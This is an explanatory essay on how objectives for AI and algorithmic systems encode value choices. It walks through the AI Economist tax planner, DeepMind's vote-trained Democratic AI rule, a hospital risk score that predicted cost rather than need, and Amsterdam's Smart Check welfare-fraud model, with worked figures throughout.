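In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2020) trained a planner to set income taxes in a simulated economy. Four workers move around a grid, collect wood and stone, trade them, and build houses. A house earns its builder 11.3 to 22.2 coins, depending on skill. Each worker learns to maximise its own utility, which rises with its coins after tax and falls with its labour. Even for this selfish objective, the designers had to decide how quickly an extra coin loses value as a worker gets richer, and how much labour each action takes.

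Without taxes, the workers specialised. The least skilled gathered materials and sold them to the most skilled, who built houses. Incomes were very unequal across the workers.

The planner can tax these incomes in each of ten tax years. It sets a rate for each of seven income brackets at the start of the year and shares the revenue equally among the workers at the end. All workers face the same rates. The planner observes what they own and earn but not how skilled they are, so it cannot tax skill directly. The workers learn to respond to the taxes while the planner learns from their responses. Because this can make training unstable, Zheng and colleagues first trained the workers without taxes and then raised the maximum rate gradually.

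### What equality times output counts

The planner's score is equality multiplied by output, which is the total number of coins. Equality is based on the Gini coefficient and runs from 0, when one worker owns everything, to 1, when all workers own the same amount.

An economy with equality of 0.8 and output of 1,000 therefore scores 800, as does one with equality of 0.4 and output of 2,000. Doubling output always makes up for halving equality. A designer who cared more about equality could square it before multiplying, and the first economy would then score 640 and the second 320. Choosing between these formulas is a moral decision that training the planner cannot settle.

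The product also has a less obvious consequence. For four workers, it equals total output minus a third of the sum of the gaps between every pair of workers. If *x*₁ is the poorest worker's wealth and *x*₄ the richest's, this simplifies to

2*x*₁ + (4/3)*x*₂ + (2/3)*x*₃ + 0*x*₄.

This is a generalised Gini welfare function in which the richest worker's coins have no weight. The next table shows three economies with the same score.

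| Economy | Coins, from poorest to richest | Output | Equality | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200, 200, 200, 400 | 1,000 | 0.8 | 800 |
| B | 200, 200, 200, 1,400 | 2,000 | 0.4 | 800 |
| C | 0, 300, 600, 1,100 | 2,000 | 0.4 | 800 |

Moving from A to B gives the richest worker 1,000 more coins and takes nothing from anyone, yet the score doesn't change. The product therefore fails Weng's third principle, that an outcome is better if somebody gains and nobody loses. C also scores 800, although it leaves the poorest worker with nothing. Maximin would rank C last, while the utilitarian total would rank A last. With only two workers, the product is twice the poorer one's wealth, so it ranks outcomes the same way as maximin.

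The richest worker's earnings still affect the score indirectly, because the planner can tax them and share them out. Labour is not part of the score. If each worker ends up with as many coins in one economy as in another, both economies get the same score, even if the workers in one had to work twice as hard.

### Three rival tax systems

Zheng and colleagues compared the planner with a free market, the 2018 US federal schedule and a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez. The US rates rise from 10% to 37%. Saez's formula sets the tax rate at each income level to

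(1 − *G*) / (1 − *G* + *αe*),

where *G* is the weight society gives to people above that income, *α* describes the shape of the income distribution, and *e* is the elasticity, which measures how strongly people's incomes respond to tax. If *G* is 0.5, *α* is 2 and *e* is 0.5, the rate is 33%. If people respond twice as strongly, it falls to 20%.

The learned planner scored 16% higher than Saez's formula, the best of the three alternatives. Compared with the free market, it raised equality by 47% and reduced output by 11%. Its tax schedule was unusual, with a higher top rate than the other systems but a lower rate on incomes just below the top bracket.

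The 16% lead partly reflects an uneven comparison, since the planner was trained to maximise the product and Saez's formula was not tuned for it. A fuller version of the work, also called *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021), made the comparison fairer by trying many elasticities in Saez's formula and keeping the one that worked best for each objective. The planner's lead on the product was then about 12% with four workers and 8.6% with ten. In a simpler economy, where each worker makes a single decision and Saez's formula is known to be optimal, the planner learned nearly the same taxes as the formula.

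The formula does worse in the larger economy because it assumes that workers don't affect each other. When the planner taxed high incomes more heavily, the best builder bought less wood and stone, and the poorest workers earned less even though the higher rates didn't apply to them.

The 2021 version also used a second objective, the average of the workers' utilities with more weight on those with lower incomes. The paper calls this "utilitarian", although the utilitarian total has no such weights. Saez's formula always beat the US schedule by this measure, but the US schedule often did better by equality times output, especially with ten workers. A government could therefore use the simulation to see what each tax system would do to the simulated workers, but which system was better depended on the objective chosen.

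### Earning in alternate years

Some workers learned to reduce their taxes by earning a lot in one year and little in the next. This works when the rate falls as income rises. Suppose the tax is 50% on the first 100 coins in a year and 20% on anything above that. A worker who earns 100 coins in each of two years pays 100 in tax. One who earns 200 in the first year and nothing in the second pays only 70. If the two rates are swapped, the steady worker pays 40 and the other still pays 70.

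Zheng and colleagues found this behaviour under the learned planner and under Saez's formula, but not under the US schedule, whose rates only rise with income. The learned planner still scored highest, because it had trained alongside workers who were trying to avoid its taxes. That training covers only the avoidance that the simulation allows, while real taxpayers can also emigrate or hire accountants. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the welfare ranking depends on the chosen welfare function and on workers having no responses outside the modelled actions.

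In 2020, Zheng and colleagues also tested one of the learned tax schedules on people playing for real money. It scored about as well as Saez's formula on equality multiplied by output, and better on a measure that favoured the poorest. But the test was easier than the original problem. The players couldn't trade, and the researchers had cut the bracket limits to a third of their original values because people produced less than the simulated workers. People also blocked each other's access to resources, which the simulated workers had not learned to do.

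Tacchetti and colleagues, who include one of the AI Economist's designers, later criticised the taxes it produced. Rates were above 50% at all incomes and reached 80% for people on lower incomes. Voters seem unlikely to accept such rates, but the planner's score did not include acceptance. Later systems have changed the planner more than its aim, which is still to balance productivity and equality. *TaxAgent* (2025) uses a language model to set taxes and reports better social outcomes than Saez's formula, while *Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning* (2025) trains a new planner in the same simulated economy.

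### Votes in place of a formula

In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) wanted to avoid building researchers' own values into the planner, so they trained it to find a rule that people would vote for.

Four people play an investment game for ten rounds. In each round one player receives 10 coins, and the other three receive the same smaller number, or also 10 in the equal version. Each player decides how many coins to keep and how many to put into a public fund. The fund grows by 60%, and a rule divides it among the players. The learned rule had three main rivals:

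- The strict egalitarian rule gives everybody an equal share.
- The libertarian rule gives each player their own contribution back, plus 60%.
- The liberal egalitarian rule divides the fund according to the fraction of their coins that each player contributed.

Suppose the rich player contributes 5 of their 10 coins and each of the others contributes both of theirs. The 11 coins grow to 17.6.

| Rule | Paid to the rich player | Paid to each other player |
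|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Libertarian | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| Liberal egalitarian | 2.5 | 5.0 |

Each rule has a weakness. Under equal shares, a player gets back only 0.4 coins for each coin they contribute, and contributions fell over time. The libertarian rule encouraged people to contribute but preserved the initial inequality. The liberal egalitarian rule gave the rich player little reason to take part. When the others contribute everything, the rich player ends the round with 6.4 coins if they contribute all 10, but keeps 10 if they contribute nothing.

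Koster and colleagues collected games from several thousand people and trained neural networks to imitate how they played, because training a planner directly on people would have taken too long. They then trained the planner to win as many of these simulated players' votes as possible against the liberal egalitarian rule, which had been the strongest in a simulated tournament. Finally, new groups of people played ten rounds under the learned rule and ten under a rival, and voted for the rule they wanted to play under again.

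This procedure relies on people's votes instead of a definition of fairness. If people dislike both free riders and large inequalities, a rule that balances these concerns should win votes, and the researchers don't have to decide how much output a gain in equality is worth. Companies use the same idea when they train language models on people's preferences between answers. Arrow's impossibility result doesn't apply to a vote between two rules, because it concerns three or more options.

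### The rule that won

The learned rule received 66.2% of the votes against the strict egalitarian rule, 60.8% against the libertarian rule and 54.5% against the liberal egalitarian rule. Koster and colleagues' 2022 preprint, *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, also gives the learned rule's vote share at each level of inequality.

| Coins given to (rich player, each other player) | Against strict egalitarian | Against libertarian | Against liberal egalitarian |
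|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 2 | 57% | 62% | 44% |
| 10, 4 | 70% | 67% | 52% |
| 10, 6 | 63% | 58% | 58% |
| 10, 8 | 69% | 58% | 51% |
| 10, 10 | 71% | 60% | 65% |

Most of its wins were clear, but it lost to the liberal egalitarian rule when starting positions were most unequal, which is when a fair rule matters most.

Like the liberal egalitarian rule, the learned rule paid players according to the fraction of their coins they contributed, but it returned almost nothing to anyone who contributed less than about half. This gave the rich player a stronger reason to contribute and punished free riders at every level of wealth. The researchers also trained 61 people to divide the fund and paid them £2 for each vote they won. Players preferred the learned rule to these human referees 63.3% of the time, partly because the referees gave too little to poorer players who had contributed most of what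 they had.

Koster and colleagues also trained a planner on simulated players who maximised their own return. It paid mostly the three poorer players, as one might expect from a planner that needs a majority. With real people, the rich player soon stopped contributing, the fund shrank, and even the poorer players did worse. When people voted between this planner and the one trained on imitations of people, the latter received 57.2% of the votes. Designing rules for self-interested players therefore also requires data on how people learn and react, which in this case came from thousands of games.

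### What a vote leaves out

A vote implicitly compares gains between people, as the training procedure shows. The simulated players chose between rules by comparing their payouts divided by the coins they had started with. One extra coin therefore counted as a gain of 0.5 for a player who started with 2 coins, but only 0.1 for a player who started with 10, so the planner could sway the poorer player's vote with a fifth as many coins. The researchers had good reason to use this scale, because relative payout was the best predictor of how real people voted. But the model was still a proxy for real votes, and it predicted that the learned rule would get 51% against the liberal egalitarian rule in the most unequal games, where the learned rule actually got 44%.

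Votes also don't reliably show what people think is fair. In questions answered after voting, the best predictor of a player's vote was which rule they expected to be better for them personally, although judgements about fairness and about the whole group also mattered. When votes are mostly self-interested, the rule that benefits more people can win even if a few people lose a great deal.

Suppose a rule takes 3 coins from one player and gives 1 to each of the other three. It would win by three votes to one, and by the same margin if it took 30 coins and destroyed 27 of them. In the investment game, the outvoted rich player had some protection because the others needed that player's contributions, but a poor minority with nothing to withhold would lack that protection. Koster and colleagues acknowledge the danger of a "tyranny of the majority" and suggest that designers could add constraints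 to protect particular groups. Someone would then have to specify which groups to protect and from what, which is the kind of decision that voting was meant to avoid.

People outside the game have no vote. If the public fund had paid for a factory that polluted a nearby village, the rule could have been just as popular with the four players. The training data came only from participants recruited through online work platforms in Britain and the United States.

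Sætra, Borgebund and Coeckelbergh (2022), in *Avoid diluting democracy by algorithms*, object to calling this procedure democratic, arguing that democracy also requires political leadership, organised groups and public debate. Debate matters because people may change their minds when they hear others' arguments, whereas an algorithm that adds up preferences treats them as fixed. A player in the investment game could not persuade the others that a rule was unfair. Tacchetti and colleagues accept that training on votes gives only a limited version of democracy, and hope that language models could help people deliberate.

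The researchers also chose the rival rules, and a rule can win an election because its rivals are bad. Tacchetti and colleagues describe a successor, HCMD-zero, that doesn't require researchers to choose rivals. It begins with a random rule, lets people vote between two games played under it, and trains a new rule to win more votes. After about seven rounds, the resulting rule was more popular than strong rules designed by people. Researchers still have to decide who votes and how to count the votes.

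### A planner that maximised the total

Some of the same researchers then returned to a simpler objective in *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2024). They designed a game in which a planner gives four players coins from a common pool, and the players decide how many to return. The returned coins grow by 40% before going back into the pool, which holds at most 200. The planner's objective was the total number of coins the players kept over the whole game, a utilitarian measure.

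Koster and colleagues compared the learned planner with rules that gave everyone an equal share, gave shares in proportion to what players had just returned, or mixed the two. Each group played up to 40 rounds.

| Rule | Games that lasted all 40 rounds | Games that ended with all four players active |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 5% | 5% |
| Half equal, half proportional | 30% | 30% |
| Proportional | 60% | 0% |
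| Learned planner | 65% | about 36% |

Equal shares let players take without giving anything back, so the pool usually ran out. Under the proportional rule, a player who gave nothing back even once got nothing in every later round. The learned planner also excluded such players, but typically for only one to five rounds, and then made them a generous offer. It was stricter when the pool was low and shared more equally when the pool was full. Players kept far more in total under the planner than under the proportional rule, and the Gini coefficient was a little over 0.2, compared with almost 0.4 under the proportional rule.

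Maximising the utilitarian total produced a fairly equal outcome here, but in the pursuit game it led one pursuer to make most of the captures. A pursuit team could catch more by specialising, whereas this pool grew best when several people kept returning coins. A planner that maximises the total will produce equality as a by-product only if the people it would otherwise neglect help increase that total.

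Koster and colleagues then wrote a simple rule that imitated the planner. It mixes equal and proportional shares, giving the equal part a weight of (*R*/200)²², where *R* is the size of the pool. When the pool is full, all shares are equal. At 190 coins the equal part has a weight of about 32%, and at 180 only 10%. Players earned more under a retrained planner than under this rule, but their earnings were less equal. They preferred the simple rule, judged it fairer and found it easier to understand. The researchers had explained the simple rule to them, which may have made it more popular. Which of the two a designer would choose depends on whether the aim is to maximise the players' earnings or their approval.

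*Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) extends the problem to networks in which each person is also a local pool, local exchanges overlap, and some people have more connections than others. The designer of a planner for such a network has to decide whether fairness means equal treatment by one's neighbours or equal results across the whole network.

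### The planner's share of the problem

Changing the rules does give the players a simpler objective. An inequity-averse agent's objective depends on everyone else's rewards, two weights and a rate of forgetting, while a worker's objective in the simulated economy depends only on its own coins and labour. But the six questions involved in specifying an equitable objective must still be answered for the planner.

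| Question | AI Economist, 2020 | Democratic AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who counts? | The simulated workers | The four players |
| What is measured? | Coins, without labour | Votes |
| How do people compare? | A coin counts the same whoever earned it | One vote each |
| What is the baseline? | Owning no coins | The rival rule |
| How do payoffs combine? | Equality times output | Adding up votes |
| Over what period? | Ten tax years | Ten rounds under each rule |

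Giving the planner a formula such as equality times output only moves the problem from the agents to the planner. The planner's designer faces the same disagreements as someone writing a fair reward for a single agent, though outsiders can more easily inspect and dispute one public formula than thousands of private ones.

Votes helped to find a balance between equality, output and the punishment of free riders that no researcher had specified, and people preferred it to several rules that researchers had designed. But voting settles how to combine people's interests only after somebody has decided who votes, on which options and by what majority.

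Voting also gives selfish players a new way to manipulate the rules. Tacchetti and colleagues warn that participants who know their behaviour will train a planner may act to sway the final rule. For example, a rich player could refuse to contribute during training so that the planner learns to offer rich players more. The second-price auction is safe from this kind of manipulation because bidders provably do best by bidding honestly, but rules that a planner learns from data come without such a proof.

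## A hospital risk score that predicted cost instead of need

In the simulated economy, the tax planner could see exactly how many coins each worker owned. A hospital that wants to give extra help to its sickest patients has no such record of how sick they are, but it knows what their care costs. Many American health systems have therefore used software that ranks patients by predicted spending. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used products.

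### What the score decided

The software selects patients for "high-risk care management" programmes, which give people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. The programmes are expensive, so health systems want to give places to the patients who will benefit most. Health systems apply tools of this kind to about 200 million people in the United States each year, according to industry estimates.

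A hospital cannot measure the benefit directly, because it sees how each patient does either with the programme or without it, but not both. Health systems instead assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most, and developers build software that predicts future needs from past data.

The product that Obermeyer and colleagues studied used a year of insurance claims to predict each patient's total medical spending in the following year. Its inputs included age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs, but not race. At the hospital in the study, patients with scores above the 97th percentile were automatically identified for enrolment, and doctors were prompted to consider enrolling those above the 55th.

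The researchers compared the scores of 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients with their health in the year the score was meant to predict. At the 97th percentile of risk scores, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients averaged 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score. The difference in blood sugar control alone implied a 30% difference in mortality.

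The researchers simulated a correction to see how this affected enrolment. They replaced healthier white patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally sick. The Black share of the automatically selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

### Equal spending, unequal sickness

Black and white patients with similar scores went on to have similar medical spending. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, average spending in the following year was $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. Statisticians call a score calibrated if people with the same score have the same average outcome in every group. This score was roughly calibrated for cost but not for health. Different fairness tests can conflict, but here the same test gave opposite results for the two outcomes.

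The two results differ because the care of Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than that of White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The gap was still $1,144 when Obermeyer and colleagues compared patients with the same specific illnesses. Black patients had less surgery and specialist care, and more emergency care and dialysis.

Every patient in the study had insurance, but insurance doesn't provide transport, childcare or time off work. Discrimination and distrust can also reduce the care people receive. In one trial the paper cites, Black patients accepted more preventive care when researchers randomly assigned them a Black doctor.

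A hypothetical example shows how this gap affects a ranking. Patients A and B each have four chronic conditions and would benefit equally from the one available place. A sees specialists regularly, but B often can't get time off work to see them.

| Patient | Conditions | Spending next year | Predicted from diagnoses only | Predicted from diagnoses and past spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | $9,000 | $8,100 | $9,000 |
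| B | 4 | $7,200 | $8,100 | $7,200 |

A model given only diagnoses predicts the average cost for both patients, so it is wrong by $900 each time and the hospital would have to toss a coin to choose between them. Adding past spending to the model's inputs eliminates the error, but A then gets the place every time, and B's chance falls from a half to zero.

Suppose also that each further condition adds $1,800 to either patient's spending. B then needs a fifth condition to get the same score as A. The researchers found roughly this gap at the 97th percentile, where Black patients had one more condition than white patients with the same score.

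Changing one person's units, as in the opening example of three policies, has the same effect. A dollar of spending represented more illness in a Black patient than in a white one, so spending did not measure need on a common scale. It is a common scale for whoever pays the bills, because a dollar costs them the same whichever patient it is spent on.

### Why developers chose cost

Insurers already record what they pay for every patient, all in the same unit, but nobody has a comparable record of need. Obermeyer and colleagues point out that health has many dimensions and no single precise measure. The programmes also exist partly to reduce costs, so predicting spending looked close to what insurers wanted.

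Other organisations made the same choice. Non-profit hospitals, academic groups and government agencies built similar tools, and the Society of Actuaries evaluated the ten most widely used algorithms by how well they predicted cost.

*An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms* (Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes a policymaker's social welfare function from the private objective of an algorithm's designer. In the hospital, one prediction of spending had to serve both purposes.

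Total cost was an easy objective to write, but it was a flawed proxy even for the payer's own financial interest. Finding expensive patients saves a payer money only if the programme can reduce their costs. Care management mainly prevents medical crises, and it increases spending on primary care and help at home. The payer would therefore do better to look for avoidable costs, which the researchers defined as those from emergency visits and hospital stays. A model trained to predict avoidable costs selected patients who accounted for 21.5% of them, compared with 18.7% for a model trained on total costs.

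### Incomplete contracts

Economists have long studied a similar problem in employment and other contracts. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare reward functions to contracts that pay one person to act for another. A complete contract would specify the reward for every action in every circumstance. Real contracts have gaps because the parties can't foresee everything, drafting is costly, and courts can't always verify what happened. Designers leave gaps in reward functions for similar reasons, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield count unfair algorithms among the results.

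When only part of a job is easy to measure, rewarding that part can do harm. Teachers paid according to their pupils' test scores may spend more time on test preparation and less on creative problem-solving. Mechanics paid for each completed repair may recommend unnecessary repairs. Economists concluded that when an employer cannot reward other important work, it can be better to weaken such a reward or leave it out.

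In the hospital, the measurable task was finding patients who would be expensive, and the unmeasured one was finding sick patients who had received little care. The comparison with teachers is imperfect, because the software did not shift effort from one task to the other. It did harm because the programme had few places, and those given to patients with higher spending were unavailable to sicker patients with lower spending. Goodhart's law doesn't quite fit either, since spending was already a poor measure of need before anyone made it a target.

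Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also explain why incomplete contracts often work between people. A robot rewarded only for carrying boxes across a room would knock over a vase in its path, but a worker paid only to do the same job will walk around it, because law and custom supply terms that the contract leaves out.

Doctors could have corrected for what the score left out, because they reviewed information about patients above the 55th percentile before deciding whom to enrol. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. Obermeyer and colleagues simulated choosing patients at random from those with similar scores, at the programme's actual enrolment rates, and got 18.3%. They conclude that doctors corrected a small part of the bias, but the reported P value for the difference is 0.83, so it could easily be due to chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health within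 each band of scores would have made the group 26.9% Black.

### Retraining on a different label

One could object that the developers chose a bad label, the outcome that a model learns to predict, and could simply choose a better one. Obermeyer and colleagues take this view and write that "label biases are fixable". They trained three new models in the same way, without race as an input, and changed only the label. The table describes the patients at or above the 97th percentile of each model's scores.

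| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting chronic conditions instead of total costs nearly doubled the proportion of Black patients in the selected group. The group's share of all spending was about a quarter smaller, but its share of avoidable spending was almost the same, so a payer who wanted to prevent emergencies would have lost very little by switching.

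None of the models came near the 46.5% in the simulated correction. That simulation compared patients by the conditions they actually had, whereas a model has to predict them.

The researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated their analysis on about 3.7 million patients across the country. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The two teams then tried a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

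The objection is therefore largely right about this case. No theorem prevented a fix, as one did when a designer tried to make two children share doughnuts through a Markov reward. The developers didn't need a new learning algorithm, and the hospital already had the necessary data. The objection leaves open how anyone was supposed to notice the problem and what it takes to choose a better label.

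### Who notices

The software would have passed the usual checks, since it did not use race and it predicted costs accurately for both groups. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) argues that a conventional validity check would have approved the model because cost is a reliable measure of how much care people use. *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2021) describes bias from a badly measured proxy as harder to detect than other kinds.

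The researchers found the problem because they had the software's inputs, scores and objective, and the same patients' medical records. Outsiders rarely have all of these, since most such software is proprietary. A patient who was never offered a place would have had no reason to suspect the score.

Payers would not have found the problem in their accounts either, because the spending forecasts were accurate. An organisation that chooses a poor proxy for its own interest has a reason to investigate because it bears the loss, but when the proxy is a poor measure of other people's needs, the loss falls on them. Self-interest did not reliably protect even the payers, who kept predicting total costs when predicting avoidable costs would have suited them better.

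Detecting this kind of bias can take little data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care Datasets* (2025) tests a method called AEquity on this case, using 1,024 patient records, or 3% of those available. The method compares possible labels and helps select the one that produces the least bias. Somebody still has to suspect the label, know the patients' race and collect data for the alternative labels.

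Kusner and Loftus (2020), in *The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms*, recommend drawing a causal diagram before training. Here, the diagram would show that costs depend on access to care as well as on illness. This would expose the doubtful assumption that cost reflects need, but only if the person drawing the diagram knew that access differed between the groups.

### What a better label costs

Counting chronic conditions measures need better than counting dollars, but it is still a proxy. A condition enters the record only after someone diagnoses it, and Black patients in the study made fewer outpatient visits than white patients (4.31 a year against 4.94) despite being sicker. So the new label could miss illness for some of the same reasons as the old one.

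A simple count also gives every condition the same weight. An underactive thyroid counts as much as diabetes with complications, although the diabetes is usually much more serious. In the study, 9% of white patients and 5% of Black patients had an underactive thyroid, while 2% of white patients and 7% of Black patients had diabetes with complications. Giving more weight to serious conditions would therefore change which patients the programme selected, and a designer would have to decide how much weight to give each condition.

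Using laboratory results still requires these decisions. *Advancing health equity in proactive health management* (2026) discusses the ethnicity adjustment that British clinicians used with equations for estimating kidney function. Critics questioned the adjustment because it could change Black patients' estimates and affect their eligibility for specialist care or a transplant.

Even if a hospital knew exactly how much care each patient needed, it still wouldn't know whether the neediest patients would benefit most. Some may be too ill for extra appointments to help, while those appointments might help a less sick patient avoid a crisis. The manufacturer's combined label also requires someone to decide how much a patient's health should count against the payer's costs.

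Developing a new label also costs money. Obermeyer and colleagues say it requires knowledge of the field, suitable data and repeated experiments, and they note that private companies already invest heavily in better labels for predicting consumer behaviour. The researchers worked with the manufacturer for free. Fixing the label cost little for an industry of this size, but the patients who stood to benefit did not commission the software.

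### Scores and regulation since 2019

The researchers hoped their example would persuade other manufacturers to change their labels, but *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) reports that developers often still design these tools to predict future spending. *Advancing health equity* finds that researchers often use spending or visits to represent health because true health is hard to measure.

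The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) addressed such tools in the "patient care decision support tools" section of a 2024 rule against discrimination in federally funded healthcare (Federal Register, 2024). Hospitals and other providers had until 1 May 2025 to start making reasonable efforts to identify their uses of these tools, as the American College of Radiology's *Scope of Practice and Prior Authorization Bills Take Center Stage* explains. The college added that a reorganisation at HHS and the removal of online guidance had made future enforcement less certain.

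The rule excludes software for billing and other administrative work, according to Crowell's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions*. It would probably cover a prediction of spending if a hospital used it to choose patients for extra care, but not if the hospital used it only to plan its budget.

In October 2025 a federal court struck down the parts of the rule that concerned gender identity. HHS's *Notice of Vacatur Regarding Certain Provisions* (2026) confirms that the rest of the rule, including the section on decision tools, remains in force.

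Another route for challenging such a score has closed. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits discrimination by race, colour or national origin in federally funded programmes. Federal agencies had long applied it to disparate impact, where a neutral rule disproportionately harms one group even if nobody intends it. The hospital score is a clear example because it ignored race and still disadvantaged Black patients.

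A 2001 Supreme Court decision barred private individuals from suing on this ground, so enforcement depended on the agencies. The Justice Department removed disparate-impact liability from its Title VI regulations in December 2025 (National Law Review, *DOJ Eliminates Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VI*, 2026). HHS announced the same change to its own regulations on 23 July 2026 in *HHS Restores Title VI's Promise of Equal Protection for All*. The HHS change took effect immediately and without public consultation, according to LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations*.

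HHS can therefore no longer use its Title VI regulations against a score that unintentionally harms one racial group. It is unclear how strictly the department will apply the surviving rule on decision tools to such harm. That rule also places the duty on hospitals and other providers, which mostly use software that somebody else built.

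## Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model: fairness tests that conflict

The hospital score was unfair because cost was a poor proxy for need, and a better label removed much of the unfairness. Even with a good label, designers have to decide what makes a set of predictions fair, and the usual definitions conflict. Amsterdam faced this problem with Smart Check, a model that selected welfare applications for investigation. Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw reported on it in 2025. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* explains that the city gave the three newsrooms versions of the model and ran their tests on its own data.

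### A model meant to investigate fewer people

Caseworkers in Amsterdam review every welfare application and pass suspicious ones to investigators, who can request bank records, summon applicants and visit their homes. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an MIT Technology Review article republished by the Pulitzer Center.

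The city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to take over the first screening. It wanted to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of those investigations. One internal document projected savings of €2.4 million a year and up to 125 fewer people facing debt collection. Applicants who receive too much have to pay it back. *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (Trouw, 2025) describes the aim as preventing such debts rather than catching as many fraudsters as possible.

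The model calculated a risk score from 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets and previous benefits, and flagged applications that scored above 0.56. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid substitutes for them, such as postcodes. They used a type of model whose workings people can inspect, and the city assessed its effects on privacy and human rights. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the public Algorithm Register, one employee would check each flag, another would investigate, and a third would make the final decision. The consultancy Deloitte and the city's data protection officer approved the project.

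The Participation Council, a committee of benefit recipients and advocates, called for the experiment to end in March 2022. It argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent and that using the algorithm was disproportionate. The developers removed age and some other variables in response to its criticism but went ahead with the model.

### Four tests of the same model

The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. It then tested the model on recent applications and had experts recheck the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* compares the original model's results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants on four measures. In the table, "innocent" means an application did not warrant investigation.

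| Measure | Non-Dutch | Dutch | Who fares worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants flagged | 53.0% | 34.6% | Non-Dutch |
| Flags that were wrong | 33.3% | 39.6% | Dutch |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 17.7% | 13.7% | Non-Dutch |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of innocent applicants | 43.9% | 25.9% | Non-Dutch |

An innocent non-Dutch applicant was 70% more likely to be flagged than an innocent Dutch one. Yet a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake. These findings about the same decisions are compatible because, judging from the figures, about 60% of the non-Dutch applications warranted investigation, compared with 47% of the Dutch ones.

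Those percentages may be biased. The labels came from past investigations, and the city admitted its labelling was open to subjective interpretation. If caseworkers had been too quick to find fault with non-Dutch applicants, the model would have learned to do the same, and tests based on the labels could miss that bias.

The city chose the third measure, wrongly flagged people as a share of all applicants, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. By this measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch ones, people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as likely as those with a Western one, and men 14% more likely than women. The city also tested its caseworkers and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag Dutch people and women.

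Equalising the chosen measure would not have equalised the risk to innocent people. Suppose the model had wrongly flagged 15% of all applicants in each group. Given the percentages above, it would have flagged 37% of innocent non-Dutch applicants and 28% of innocent Dutch ones, because a smaller share of non-Dutch applicants were innocent.

### Reweighting, and a reversal in the pilot

The developers tried to remove the bias by changing how much each past case counted in training. Suppose 60 of 100 non-Western applicants and 40 of 100 Western ones had warranted investigation. If each non-Western case that warranted investigation counts as 5/6 of a case and each that didn't counts as 5/4, with the weights swapped for Western applicants, the weighted rate is 50% for both groups. Characteristics that only indicate nationality then become less useful for prediction during training.

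Lighthouse confirmed that the reweighted model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants. However, the gap between the two groups in the share of flags that were wrong grew substantially. The gap between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city had not examined, also grew substantially. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned that correcting for one characteristic would not protect people with particular combinations of characteristics, such as women with a migration background.

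In 2023 the city used the model on nearly 1,600 live applications. The model was now biased in the opposite direction, as the caseworkers had been. It was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model also led to more investigations, which were barely more likely to find anything.

The threshold was probably part of the problem. More than half of the training cases had warranted investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people, so a model trained on those cases would tend to flag too many. Raising the threshold could have reduced flags, but Lighthouse found the reversed bias harder to explain. Chance may have contributed, since rates for small groups are unreliable.

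The city gives a more favourable account on its research site, openresearch.amsterdam, where it says that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The sources also disagree about whether caseworkers screened the same applications during the pilot, which would have provided a direct comparison. But they agree that the city stopped the pilot because it could not be sure the model did not discriminate. Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot in November 2023, and the city council agreed the following April. The project had cost an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

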